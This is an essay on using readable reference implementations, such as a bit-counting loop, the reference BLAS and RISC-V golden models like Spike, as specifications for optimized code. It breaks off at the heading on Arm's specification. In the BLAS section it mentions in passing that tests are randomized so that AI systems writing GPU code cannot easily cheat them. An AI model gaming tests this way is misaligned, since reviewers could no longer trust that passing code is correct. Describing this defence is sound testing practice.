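# Readable reference implementations as the specification of optimized code

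## What a reference implementation is and what it promises a reviewer

A reference implementation is a program written to be read and trusted, and its behavior defines what an optimized version must do. The reference is usually short and slow, while the optimized version runs faster or uses less memory. Engineers keep such pairs in numerical libraries, video decoders, cryptographic code and cloud systems, and in processor design, where the reference is called a golden model.

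The pairs exist because making code faster tends to make it less clear. To make a program fast, a programmer merges steps, reorders them and relies on details of the processor, and the result can be very hard to check by eye even when it is correct. Sometimes the fastest code is also simple, and no second version is needed. Cox argued in 2011 that converting binary fractions to decimal text is simple as long as it doesn't have to be fast, but Cox (2026) presents nearly trivial printing code that is faster than every other known algorithm.

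Elsewhere, a reviewer who has both versions could read the slow one, check that the two agree, and skip the fast one. This idea has become more interesting with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean, has proposed something like this for AI-written code. How much a reviewer can skip depends on what "agree" means, as a very small program can show.

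### Counting bits two ways

A computer stores an integer as a row of bits, often 32 of them. Suppose a program needs to know how many of the 32 are 1. Anderson (1997), in *Bit Twiddling Hacks*, collected several ways of doing it, from a plain loop to a version with no loop at all. In the C language the two extremes look like this:

```c
int count_slow(uint32_t x) {
    int count = 0;
    while (x != 0) {
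        count = count + (x & 1);   /* add the rightmost bit */
        x = x >> 1;                /* then drop it */
    }
    return count;
}

int count_fast(uint32_t x) {
    x = x - ((x >> 1) & 0x55555555);
    x = (x & 0x33333333) + ((x >> 2) & 0x33333333);
    x = (x + (x >> 4)) & 0x0F0F0F0F;
    return (x * 0x01010101) >> 24;
}
```

The expression `x & 1` gives the rightmost bit, and `x >> 1` shifts every bit one place to the right, dropping the rightmost. Given 10110110, the loop reads the bits in the order 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and its running total goes 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. It then stops because only zeros remain. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the loop is correct.

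The fast version treats the word as a row of small counters. Hacker's Delight's *Counting Bits* recommends the method for machines that have no bit-counting instruction: add neighboring bits to get a count for each pair, add neighboring pairs to get a count for each group of four, and so on. All the additions at one level happen in a single operation on the whole word. For the same eight bits:

| Stage | Bits, grouped | Counts |
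|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 11 01 10 | |
| After the first line | 01 10 01 01 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| After the second | 0011 0010 | 3, 2 |
| After the third | 00000101 | 5 |

The first line counts the 1s in each pair of bits. A pair with left bit *a* and right bit *b* has the value 2*a* + *b*, so subtracting *a* leaves *a* + *b*, the number of 1s. The constant 0x55555555, which is 0101... in binary, keeps only the shifted left bits. In a full 32-bit word, the third line leaves four counts, one per byte. Multiplying by 0x01010101 adds the word to copies of itself shifted by 8, 16 and 24 places, which sums all four counts in the top byte, and the last shift moves that byte to the bottom. The total is at most 32, so it cannot overflow the byte.

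Anderson counts 12 operations for this version, whatever the input. A University of Miami course note, *Counting ones in a binary number*, gives 32 steps and 160 operations for a close relative of the plain loop. But the fast version is harder to read. Slatkin (2013), in *Cool list of bit twiddling hacks*, compared it with a loop from Kernighan and Ritchie's C textbook and wrote that the loop "makes sense to me" while the other "is insane". Even that loop takes some thought, because it computes `x & (x - 1)`, which erases the lowest 1 in the word. It finishes 10110110 in five rounds, where `count_slow` takes eight. For a reference, saving those rounds probably isn't worth the extra explanation.

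### The requirement, and how far testing can settle it

Write *R* for the reference, *F* for the optimized version and *D* for the domain, meaning the set of inputs on which the two must agree. The requirement is then:

for every *x* in *D*, *F*(*x*) = *R*(*x*).

Equality is sometimes too strict. Computers round fractional numbers, so a fast program that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total without being wrong. The team then replaces "=" with a looser relation, for example that *F*(*x*) and *R*(*x*) differ by at most some small ε.

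The choice of the domain *D* matters as much. Anderson's quickest test for whether a number is a power of 2 wrongly accepts 0, and his quickest way to find the smaller of two integers works only if their difference fits in an ordinary signed integer. Each meets the requirement only if *D* excludes the inputs it handles wrongly.

Differential testing means running both programs on the same inputs and reporting any difference in their results. For bit counting, a tester can try every input. There are 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion, and the slow loop averages 31 rounds on each, for a total of roughly 133 billion rounds. At four billion rounds a second, one processor core finishes in 33 seconds, and sixteen cores take about two. Anderson tested part of his collection this way, on every possible input of a 32-bit machine. Programmers also test production code this way. In llama.cpp, a program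 for running language models on ordinary computers, the test file *test double float* covers functions that were switched from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. It compares the old and new versions on every finite 32-bit floating-point number. Heavier functions take longer to test. According to a comment in *float test.cc*, a test of all 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 12 minutes on a single thread.

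Comparing two programs on every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A function of two 64-bit arguments has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A million machines, each comparing a trillion pairs a second, would need some ten trillion years. The alternatives are sampling and proof. To sample, someone writes an input generator, the code that chooses the inputs for the comparison. An equivalence proof is a machine-checked proof that the two programs agree on every permitted input. Randal Bryant, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, checked almost all of Anderson's collection with his verification system, Uclid, and Anderson's exhaustive runs covered the rest.

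### What a reviewer still has to read or trust

Suppose the comparison passes. The requirement itself shows where mistakes can survive, because each part of it is something that a person chose.

A reviewer has to read the reference, *R*. That is easy for `count_slow`, but even a one-line program can be wrong. Anderson's collection includes a fast way to compute an absolute value, and next to it the obvious way, which returns −*v* if *v* is negative and *v* otherwise. A signed 32-bit integer can hold −2,147,483,648 but not the positive number of the same size. The entry had been public since at least 2003 when, in December 2007, a reader complained that the fast version returned a negative result for that input. Four months later another reader pointed out that the obvious version could overflow too. On ordinary hardware both would have returned the same negative number, so a test of all 4.3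 billion inputs would have found no difference. Engineers call a mistake shared by both versions a common-mode error, and comparing the versions cannot reveal it.

The reviewer also needs to check the comparison, both the relation it applies and the code that applies it. The llama.cpp test starts by undefining NDEBUG, a compiler setting that many projects turn on for released programs. When NDEBUG is on, C's standard `assert` statements compile to nothing, so a test built from them passes whatever the two functions return. One defense is mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately break a program in small ways to see whether its tests fail. If the comparison still passes after someone changes one digit of a constant in `count_fast`, it isn't checking much.

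Then come the inputs. Imagine a fast bit counter that keeps only the lowest five bits of its answer. Five bits reach 31, so the counter is right on every word except the one made entirely of 1s, for which it returns 0. A million random inputs have about one chance in 4,300 of including that word. A generator that always adds the extreme values finds the fault at once, which is why a reviewer who skips the fast code should at least read the generator. Large numbers can mislead here. *exhaustive32_64.cpp*, a test from a library that converts text to numbers, loops over all 2^32 bit patterns of a 32-bit fraction, but uses them to test the conversion to 64-bit fractions, of which it therefore reaches about one in four billion. (It has no reference, either. It turns each number into text and back and checks that the same number returns. Testers call whatever decides whether an output is right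 a test oracle. A reference is one sort of oracle and a round trip like this is another.)

Finally, the reference leaves some things unspecified. The requirement covers only results, not time or memory. `count_slow` takes one round for the number 1 and 32 rounds for any number whose leftmost bit is set, so someone who times it learns something about the input. `count_fast` does the same work every time. The two are equivalent by the formula, but the difference in timing matters a great deal if the number is secret. Comparing the two functions also can't show whether the surrounding program should be counting bits at all.

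### A reference that people only read

All this assumes that somebody runs the two versions against each other, but many programs described as the clear version of something are not paired with another version in this way. A well-known example is microgpt, a single 200-line Python file that Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. It trains a GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, on a list of first names and then invents new ones. In *microgpt.py*, Karpathy (2026) wrote, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." He worked hard to make it clear, and *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes him on getting the file down from 243 lines after finding a simpler way to compute gradients, the quantities that steer training. His post introducing the script, *microgpt*, calls it an "art project".

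Microgpt is an excellent explanation of how language models of this kind work, but no production system has to match its output, and none could as it stands. Karpathy followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 but replaced two of its mathematical functions with simpler ones and left out some of its parameters, so the two would give different numbers even at the same size. Reading microgpt can't show someone whether a particular fast implementation has a bug, because no test checks that the two agree.

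A programmer could close the gap by writing a fast version of exactly this model, loading the same parameters and requiring the same output up to rounding, since the script fixes its random seed and its runs are repeatable. Microgpt would then be a reference in the full sense because of how people used it, with no change to the file.

### Pseudo-oracles and the quarrel over executable specifications

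The idea of checking one program against another is much older than coding agents. Davis and Weyuker began a 1981 paper by noting that programmers usually run a program on a few cases and consider it correct if the answers are right. This requires someone to know the right answers, and for many programs nobody does, because the program was written to find them. Davis and Weyuker proposed writing a second program independently to the same specification. They called it a pseudo-oracle, "pseudo" because the two programs may agree on a wrong answer. If the two disagree, either could be at fault. With a reference implementation, by convention, the fast version is treated as wrong unless someone decides to amend the reference.

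The second program can be far shorter than the first if its language is more expressive. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, imagined checking fifty lines of production code against three lines of Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for answers. Wayne called this speculation. A similar idea was disputed decades earlier in a debate over executable specifications, which are statements of required behavior that can be run.

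Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to what a machine can execute. They held that a specification should state the properties a result must have, and that an executable one also ends up describing a way to compute it. Their best example is sorting when some records share a key. If the records (2, b), (2, c), (1, a) are sorted by number, (1, a) must come first, but the other two may follow in either order. An ordinary program returns only one of these orders. If that program is the specification, it unintentionally rules out the other order, and perhaps the fastest sorting method too.

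Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, answered Hayes and Jones by taking their examples one by one and making them run. His strongest case is the greatest common divisor. Hayes and Jones specify it as a number that divides both inputs, such that no larger number does, and they remark that this does not lead to a program for finding it. Fuchs keeps the definition nearly word for word in a logic language related to Prolog and adds the fact that no divisor of a number exceeds the number, so the computer can try every candidate. For 12 and 18 it tries 1 to 12, finds that 1, 2, 3 and 6 divide both, and keeps 6. The program is far too slow for large numbers, but it is still recognizably the definition.

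He also has a reply on sorting. In his language, the specification requires the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input, and running it produces both permitted results. I find this convincing for logic languages, but much less so for C and Python, the languages of most references, because a function there returns one answer.

The objection of Hayes and Jones still applies there, and a team has to meet it by making the allowed relation accept any output that contains the same records with their keys in order. That relation is a specification of the kind Hayes and Jones wanted, and a reviewer has to read it along with the reference.

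One of Fuchs's examples shows how easily translating a formula into executable form can introduce an error. Hamming numbers are the natural numbers with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The number 1 has no prime factors, so it satisfies the formula that Fuchs takes from Hayes and Jones, yet the list he prints from his executable version begins at 2. This error counts against his claim of a direct translation, but it also supports his main argument for running specifications, which was that people catch errors by looking at the behavior.

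Fuchs wanted users to see that behavior before anyone had built the real system. He did not expect engineers to test the finished system against it. Like Hayes and Jones, he thought it "usually not feasible" to check that a specification and an implementation produce exactly the same results. Later, *agile specifications* (2009), a paper on programs that mix ordinary code with logical statements, argued that two decades of advances might have made it possible to execute such statements directly. A desktop computer can now check a 32-bit bit counter against its specification on every possible input in less than a minute, but checking a function of two 64-bit numbers completely still requires a proof.

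## The reference BLAS and its fast replacements in numerical computing

Numerical programmers have kept a slow, readable version of matrix multiplication beside the fast ones since at least 1989, even though they can't test a fast version on every input or require its answers to match exactly. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 floating-point numbers, too many to test every combination of values, and rounding can make correct versions give different answers.

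The BLAS, or Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, is a standard set of routines for arithmetic on vectors and matrices. Netlib, the online archive that distributes the reference implementation, sorts the routines into three levels: Level 1 for vectors, Level 2 for a matrix and a vector, and Level 3 for two matrices. Programmers build larger libraries on these routines. LAPACK, which solves systems of linear equations among other things, uses the BLAS for much of its heavy arithmetic, so a user can speed it up by switching to a faster BLAS without changing LAPACK.

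Most users should replace the reference BLAS with a faster library. Netlib suggests using the reference version only "if all else fails", after trying a library from the computer's maker, such as Intel's MKL, or a free one. According to an early FreeBSD note, it was already important to replace the "reference implementation" with a version tuned to the machine.

The slow reference BLAS has stayed in use partly for convenience. The LAPACK guide on Netlib explains that it lets people run LAPACK on machines that have no other BLAS. *Using an optimized BLAS*, a developer page for ATLAS, which generates tuned libraries, recommends linking the reference after a vendor's library to supply any routines the vendor left out. Anyone can also read the reference, whereas vendors often keep their source code private, so users of those libraries have only the reference to read.

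### A triple loop and its replacement

Programmers call the routine that multiplies general matrices of 64-bit numbers DGEMM. The reference version, LAPACK's *dgemm.f*, is 380 lines long, and nearly half of them are documentation. Much of the rest checks arguments and handles variants, such as transposed matrices. Without the variants, and with C starting at zero, this is what remains:

```fortran
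do j = 1, n
  do l = 1, k
    do i = 1, m
      c(i,j) = c(i,j) + a(i,l) * b(l,j)
    end do
  end do
end do
```

To get the entry of C in row *i* and column *j*, the program multiplies each entry in row *i* of A by the matching entry in column *j* of B and adds up the products. Someone who knows the definition of matrix multiplication can check this in a minute. (The order of the loops is a small concession to speed. Fortran stores matrices column by column, and the inner loop runs down a column.)

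The loop is slow because it can fetch the same data from main memory many times. Suppose all three matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, and each takes up 134 megabytes. The loop reads all of A for every column of C. If A is too big for the cache, the small fast memory inside the processor, the processor has to fetch A from main memory 4,096 times, about 550 gigabytes in all.

A fast version cuts A into blocks of, say, 256 by 256 entries. Each block takes half a megabyte and fits in the cache. The program does all the work with one block before loading the next, so it reads A from main memory only once. It reads B 16 times and both reads and writes C 16 times, moving under 7 gigabytes in total. Real libraries block the other matrices too.

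The columns of a block lie far apart in memory, so the library first packs the block, copying its entries into one continuous stretch in the order it will use them. A short routine called a kernel then does the multiplying. Programmers often write kernels in assembly language, which is the processor's own instructions in text form. A kernel computes a small tile of C, perhaps eight entries by six. It keeps the running totals in the processor's registers and uses instructions that multiply and add several numbers at once. A library needs many kernels because processors differ.

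Debian counts 1,110,696 lines of assembly and 216,025 lines of C in its package of OpenBLAS 0.3.5, an older release of a widely used free library. An old Debian package of the reference BLAS contains 34,951 lines of Fortran and 25,931 of C, including tests and an interface for C programs. This comparison somewhat overstates the reference's advantage, since much of the assembly does the same jobs for different processors and any one machine runs only a fraction of it. But someone reviewing the whole library would still have more than a million lines to check.

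In return, users get speed. According to the LAPACK guide, the reference BLAS may give "much worse performance" than a tuned library on some machines. Netlib's *BLAS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes OpenBLAS as fairly competitive with the vendors' libraries.

A conventional fast version adds the same products as the triple loop but groups them differently, so rounding can produce different totals.

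### Comparing answers when rounding differs

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in different orders. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Neither result comes from a bug, and the reordered sum is closer to the true total of 100.8.

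Numerical analysts therefore compare each answer with the exact one and allow a certain error. For a sum of *n* products, the classical bound, which Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, use as their top grade, is:

|computed − exact| ≤ *n* · ε · (|*a*₁*b*₁| + … + |*aₙbₙ*|)

Here ε is the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. The bound holds for any order of addition. On the three-digit computer ε is 0.005, so the bound for the example is 3 × 0.005 × 100.8, or about 1.5. The two answers are off by 0.8 and 0.2, so both are within the bound. Video decoders mostly avoid this difficulty because they compute with integers, so their developers can require output that matches the reference bit for bit.

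The official test program, *dblat3.f* (Dongarra, Duff and colleagues, 1989), checks whichever BLAS the user links to it, including the reference, against its own plain multiplication rather than against the reference DGEMM. It first tests that multiplication on small integers, which involve no rounding, and stops if the result isn't exact. With the sample settings, it then calls DGEMM 17,496 times, covering six sizes for each dimension and every combination of the transposition and scaling options. After each call, it checks that DGEMM changed nothing except C and divides the error in C by the rounding scale. If the largest ratio is below 16, the routine passes; otherwise the program prints "SUSPECT".

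The test code can mark a result as suspect without failing it. Demmel and colleagues point out that the limit it enforces is very weak. The ratio can reach tens of millions, by which point about half the digits may be wrong.

The limited matrix sizes leave a bigger gap in the test. The sample settings use matrices with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 9 rows and columns, and the program accepts nothing above 65. Demmel and colleagues measured the errors of OpenBLAS, Intel's library and BLIS, another free library, and found a bend at size 256, which they attribute to the libraries starting to split each sum into blocks. The official test does not cover matrices that large, so all 17,496 calls could pass even if the code that joins those partial sums had a mistake.

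Demmel and colleagues wrote a more demanding set of tests and ran them on sizes from 32 to 1,024, with entries as small as 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and as large as 2⁵⁰⁰. The reference BLAS, OpenBLAS, BLIS, Intel's library and NVIDIA's cuBLAS all stayed within the bound. This is good evidence that the fast libraries are as accurate as the triple loop, but not that they return the same digits. Demmel and colleagues see no reason to expect them to.

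Demmel and colleagues included extreme entries because some newer methods build 64-bit multiplication out of 8-bit integer operations, which chips designed for AI perform very quickly. Two research implementations met the bound when all the entries were of similar size, but returned zero everywhere on a matrix product whose entries should all have been at least 32. Both methods give each row of A and each column of B a single scale, so the smallest entries round to zero, and in this product every large entry of A was multiplied by a tiny entry of B. NVIDIA's library can also use one of these methods, but it first checks the range of the inputs and uses ordinary arithmetic if the range is too wide. Tests with only ordinary random numbers would not have revealed the difference. Demmel and colleagues also randomize their tests to make them hard to cheat, which matters more now that AI systems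 write GPU code.

Other developers do compare directly with the reference. MPLAPACK is a version of these libraries for numbers with many more digits. According to the *MPLAPACK version 2.0.1 user manual* (2021), its developers assume that "there are no bugs in the reference BLAS". They feed random 64-bit numbers to the reference and to one of their own high-precision versions, and accept the latter if the results agree within a tolerance. They then use that version to check the others. All of these checks depend on the initial assumption, which is reasonable for ordinary numbers.

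### NaN and infinity

Treating the reference BLAS as the specification is less reasonable when a calculation overflows or has no meaningful result. A result too large to store becomes infinity, written Inf. An operation with no meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity, gives NaN, short for "not a number". Arithmetic on a NaN normally gives another NaN, so a user who finds one in the final answer knows that something went wrong earlier. *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which the reference code failed to carry a NaN through to the final answer, so the user got no warning.

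ISAMAX is a simple BLAS routine that finds the position of the entry with the largest absolute value in a vector. The reference version starts with the first entry and moves on only when it finds a larger one. Any "greater than" comparison with a NaN is false, so the routine returns 1 whenever the first entry is NaN and skips NaNs anywhere else. For example, it returns 3 for (0, NaN, 2) and 1 for (NaN, 0, 2).

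The consequences can reach the user. Take these two equations, in which one coefficient is invalid:

*x*₁ = 0
NaN · *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 1

An older version of LAPACK's solver returns *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0.5 with no sign of an error, because three routines miss the NaN. ISAMAX passes over it when choosing which row to work from. The other two routines skip multiplications by zero to save time, although zero times NaN is NaN under the standard rules of computer arithmetic. The routine that updates the remaining coefficients therefore leaves the 2 unchanged instead of computing 2 − NaN · 0, and the routine that finds the solution skips NaN · *x*₁.

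Whether skipping the multiplication by zero is a bug depends on what a NaN stands for. If it means an unknown but finite number, then zero times it is zero, and skipping the multiplication is fine. If the unknown number could be infinite, a result without a NaN is wrong. The 2022 paper follows the arithmetic standard and takes the second view, but it acknowledges an earlier proposal under which ISAMAX would ignore NaNs as missing data. The reference code can't settle the question because its programmers specified how to handle a zero without writing down what they meant a NaN to represent.

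DGEMM computes αAB + βC. If α is zero, it does not read A or B, so a NaN in either does not reach the result. Demmel and colleagues consider this correct because users expect it. According to the comments in the file, the caller need not fill in C if β is zero, but the shortcut for α appears only in the code. Several routines have shortcuts for zero. Some are promises to the user and others are incidental optimizations, and a reviewer could read every line of the reference without learning which ones a fast library has to copy.

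Demmel and colleagues think ISAMAX should return the position of the first NaN in a vector that contains one. Of the released libraries they tested, only Intel's always did. OpenBLAS, Apple's library and IBM's did not, and neither did the reference. A differential test against the reference on vectors containing NaNs would therefore have reported Intel's library as the faulty one. Demmel and colleagues proposed changing the reference and encouraging the vendors to follow.

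Even an agreed rule can't always require a particular result. Let *x* be more than half the largest number the computer can store, and add *x*, *x*, 3, −*x* and −*x*. Depending on the order of addition, the total can be infinity, minus infinity, NaN, 0 or the correct answer, 3. The proposed rule therefore doesn't require equal results. Instead, an Inf or a NaN that enters a routine or arises inside it must result in an Inf or a NaN in the output, unless there is a mathematical reason for it to vanish. In September 2026, Demmel and colleagues still listed tests for this among their future work.

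### The length of a vector

There is much less to argue about with NRM2, the routine that computes the length of a vector. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares, so the vector (3 × 10²⁰⁰, 4 × 10²⁰⁰) has length 5 × 10²⁰⁰. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold that length, but its maximum is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so the squares overflow and a program that follows the textbook formula returns infinity.

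The reference had long avoided this by dividing the entries by the largest one so far before squaring them. But if a vector contained two infinities, the reference divided infinity by infinity and returned NaN, although the length is infinite. In the 2022 tests, the reference in LAPACK 3.9.1 failed on such vectors and on some finite ones with very large or very small entries. OpenBLAS and Intel's library passed every test. So did the new routine introduced in LAPACK 3.10, which squares entries of moderate size directly and rescales only the extreme ones.

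The testers could find these faults because the length of a vector has a definition that doesn't depend on any program. If the reference had been the only authority, OpenBLAS and Intel's library would have gone from wrong to right when LAPACK 3.10 came out, without anyone changing them. In practice, the BLAS reference has less authority than the strict definition of a reference implementation would give it. It fixes the names, arguments and operations, but numerical programmers overrule it when the mathematics is clear. Where the mathematics doesn't determine the answer, as with the NaNs, somebody has to decide. A team that does treat a reference as the specification should at least record which version it means.

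### Anthropic's approximate top-k

Companies that run large language models face a similar problem in keeping fast versions consistent. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's, NVIDIA's and Google's chips, each with its own optimizations, and says it holds them to "strict equivalence standards". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One involved a fast substitute for a simple operation called top-k.

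A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Top-k keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores, and the program picks one at random, favoring the higher scores. Finding the exact top *k* among many thousands of scores takes time. A common shortcut is to divide the scores into groups, keep the best of each group, and choose among those. If *k* is 2 and the scores are 9, 8, 3 and 1, exact top-k keeps 9 and 8. With the groups (9, 8) and (3, 1), the shortcut keeps 9 and 3.

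Losing the 8 is acceptable in exchange for speed, but the errors that approximate top-k produced at Anthropic were not. A hidden bug in the compiler that translates programs for Google's chips caused it to produce faulty code for the operation. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together). The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller models, for almost two weeks.

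Users reported odd or poor answers before Anthropic had an explanation. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different chips, so the reports did not point to a single cause. InfoQ also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. The test Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, so a person had to judge them.

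Approximate top-k may correctly return a different list from exact top-k, so an automatic test could not simply have required the two to match. But the grouping method always keeps the highest score, because that score is the best in its own group. A test could have checked on every run that the highest score was returned, across the batch sizes used in production. Anthropic replaced the approximation with exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

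## Golden models in processor design

Anthropic could repair its faulty top-k by changing software, but a chip maker can't change a chip after fabricating it, so engineers try to find design mistakes before fabrication. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, put this checking at 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. They cite a 2024 industry study in which teams had on average more than 14 verification engineers at their peak, against about 12 designers, who also spent about half their time on verification.

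Much of the work of checking a processor design is comparing it with a golden model, a program that simulates the instruction set. The instruction set defines the operations available to software and the exact effect of each. The best-known golden model for RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement, is Spike, a simulator written in C++. *GVSoC* (2022), a paper on a more detailed simulator, classes Spike as a functional simulator. This means that Spike models the effect of each instruction but not the pipeline, the circuitry that lets a processor work on several instructions at once. Spike is therefore fast and much simpler than a processor, but it can't predict how long a program will take on real hardware.

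Sail is a language for writing formal specifications of instruction sets. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) uses it to specify Arm's 64-bit architecture, RISC-V and a research design with extra memory protection. Sail's tools can turn a specification into a simulator for testing or into definitions for a proof assistant.

### One instruction in lockstep

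The nonprofit lowRISC develops Ibex, a small RISC-V processor. To test it, lowRISC simulates the Ibex design and runs Spike beside it on the same program. lowRISC's *Co-simulation System* describes the central function, `step`, which the test system calls each time Ibex finishes an instruction. The call passes the instruction's address, the register that Ibex wrote and the value it wrote there. Spike then executes one instruction, and `step` checks that its address, register and value match those from Ibex. It also compares any data that Spike reads from or writes to memory with Ibex's.

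Suppose the next instruction is `lb x5, 3(x6)`, which loads one byte from memory into register x5. The byte's address is the number in register x6 plus 3. A byte has 8 bits and the register has 32, so the processor must fill the other 24. RISC-V requires it to fill them with copies of the byte's top bit, which keeps negative numbers negative. In a golden model, the whole instruction amounts to something like this:

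```
address = x[6] + 3
x[5] = sign_extend(memory[address])
```

In the processor, separate circuits fetch the instruction, decode it, compute the address, wait for the memory and pick out the byte, all while other instructions are in progress.

Let x6 hold 0x00001000, and let the byte at 0x00001003 be 0xF0, which is −16 as a signed number. Imagine that the designers made a mistake and the circuit fills the 24 bits with zeros:

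| Compared | Ibex | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction address | 0x00000104 | 0x00000104 |
| Memory address read | 0x00001003 | 0x00001003 |
| Register written | x5 | x5 |
| Value written | 0x000000F0 | 0xFFFFFFF0 |

The last row differs, so `step` returns false and the engineer can read an error message. On a real chip, the program would have continued with 240 instead of −16.

Checking every instruction catches errors that a comparison of final results would miss. If the next instruction kept only the lowest eight bits of x5, both versions would hold 0xF0 again and the mistake would no longer be visible. But the check finds an error only if the test inputs expose it. With 0x70 in memory, both versions write 0x00000070 because the top bit of the byte is 0. The same bit is 0 in half of all byte values, and none of them would reveal this fault.

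Engineers therefore run large numbers of programs, many of them random. A generator called riscv-dv produces random RISC-V programs within constraints the engineers set. Speed often limits how much they can test, because software simulations of large designs may run at only thousands of clock cycles per second. At 5,000 cycles per second, simulating one second of a two-gigahertz processor's operation would take more than four and a half days.

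*SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) extends the method to a graphics processor and calls this kind of comparison "the standard of care for RISC-V CPU cores". In one run from lowRISC's *Ibex Regression Results*, 1,511 of 1,530 tests passed, and at least one of the failures was a timeout. The tests covered 89.5 percent of the situations the engineers had listed as worth reaching. The coverage figure may be more informative than the pass rate, because there can be undetected faults in the situations the tests didn't reach.

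Some of Ibex's behavior has no counterpart in Spike. Ibex fetches instructions before it has determined whether they will be needed, so `step` does not compare instruction fetches directly. Spike also has no pipeline from which to calculate the number of clock cycles since the start, which a program can read from a register. The test system can copy some such values from Ibex to Spike, but the values would then match even if Ibex had counted incorrectly.

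### Choices that the specification leaves open

Even where Spike models a behavior, it may differ from a correct processor. Armstrong and colleagues describe an architecture specification as an envelope of allowed behavior, whereas a simulator normally does one thing in each situation. Hayes and Jones raised the same objection to executable specifications with their sorting example. The problem comes up constantly in processor design, and engineers have developed ways to handle it.

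Interrupts are the standard example. An interrupt is a signal from outside, such as a timer, that makes the processor leave its program and run a handler. Suppose one arrives during the instruction at address 0x200, and the handler starts at 0x800. Spike would go to the handler immediately afterward. A pipelined processor may already be working on the instruction at 0x204 and finish it first. RISC-V allows both. If each version responds in its own time, the comparison fails at the second instruction, although nothing is wrong:

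| Instruction completed | Processor | Spike alone | Spike with the processor's timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0x200 | 0x200 | 0x200 |
| Second | 0x204 | 0x800 | 0x204 |
| Third | 0x800 | 0x804 | 0x800 |

To get the last column, the test system for Ibex records the state of the interrupt signals as each instruction moves from the fetch stage to the next one. The record travels with the instruction, and the test system passes it to Spike when the instruction comes out at the other end. If an interrupt is waiting, Spike takes it at the next call to `step` and expects Ibex to be at the start of the handler. (When several interrupts arrive between two instructions, the test system also has to preserve their order, because some have priority over others.)

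Because the record contains the interrupts that arrived, Spike would jump to the handler even if Ibex ignored one, and the comparison would fail. A test system that sent Spike only the interrupts that Ibex responded to could not detect an ignored one.

Memory errors cause a related difficulty in testing Ibex. When the memory reports an error during an instruction fetch, the test system has to pass the error on to Spike, which has no other way to receive it. The test system can detect the error either outside the processor or inside it. With Ibex's instruction cache, only detection inside the processor works reliably, but lowRISC warns that this misses any bug that makes the cache ignore the error. A separate test of the cache covers that case.

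Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Verification for Agile Processor Development*, describe a more general approach. They work on XiangShan, a family of fast RISC-V processors with public designs, and wanted to use one simple golden model for several processors. Their tool, DiffTest, has a list of "diff-rules", each describing a difference that the specification permits and how to adjust the golden model to match the processor.

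Many of these rules concern optional register fields, and engineers can set them in the golden model before the test starts. For example, a 64-bit RISC-V processor has a register called satp that holds the location of the page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory. The location field has 44 bits, but a processor needs only enough of them for the memory it can address. A processor with 36-bit physical addresses and 4,096-byte pages needs 24. A program that writes 44 ones to the field and reads it back may get only 24 ones. A golden model that kept all 44 would report a false error, so engineers set the field's width in the model to match the processor. Xu and colleagues found at least 120 rules like this for the registers of RISC-V's most privileged mode alone.

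Other rules apply while the program runs. Suppose an operating system adds an entry to the page table and a program immediately uses the new page. In a fast processor, the new entry may still be waiting in a buffer when the address-translation circuit reads the page table from memory. The processor can then legally raise a page fault, an exception that hands control to the operating system. Spike writes to memory at once, so it raises no fault. Under the rule, DiffTest makes the golden model raise a page fault too, then checks that the processor and the model are in the same state.

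When a processor has several cores, DiffTest keeps its own record of what all of them have written to memory. If a core loads a value that differs from the one in its golden model, DiffTest checks whether another core could have written that value. If so, DiffTest copies it into the golden model and continues.

The rules let engineers keep the golden model simple, but each one also makes the comparison more lenient. A rule that allowed every unexpected page fault would also allow those caused by a broken translation circuit. Anyone who relies on the golden model instead of reading the processor design has to read the rules too, and know the specification well enough to tell whether each is justified. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that covering more rules raises confidence but never ensures correctness. Still, their tools found 33 bugs in NutShell, another RISC-V processor.

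Teams also change the golden model. For example, lowRISC says it maintains its own version of Spike, partly to model registers and interrupt behavior specific to Ibex. Ibex's golden model therefore differs slightly from the one other RISC-V teams use.

### Testing Arm's specification

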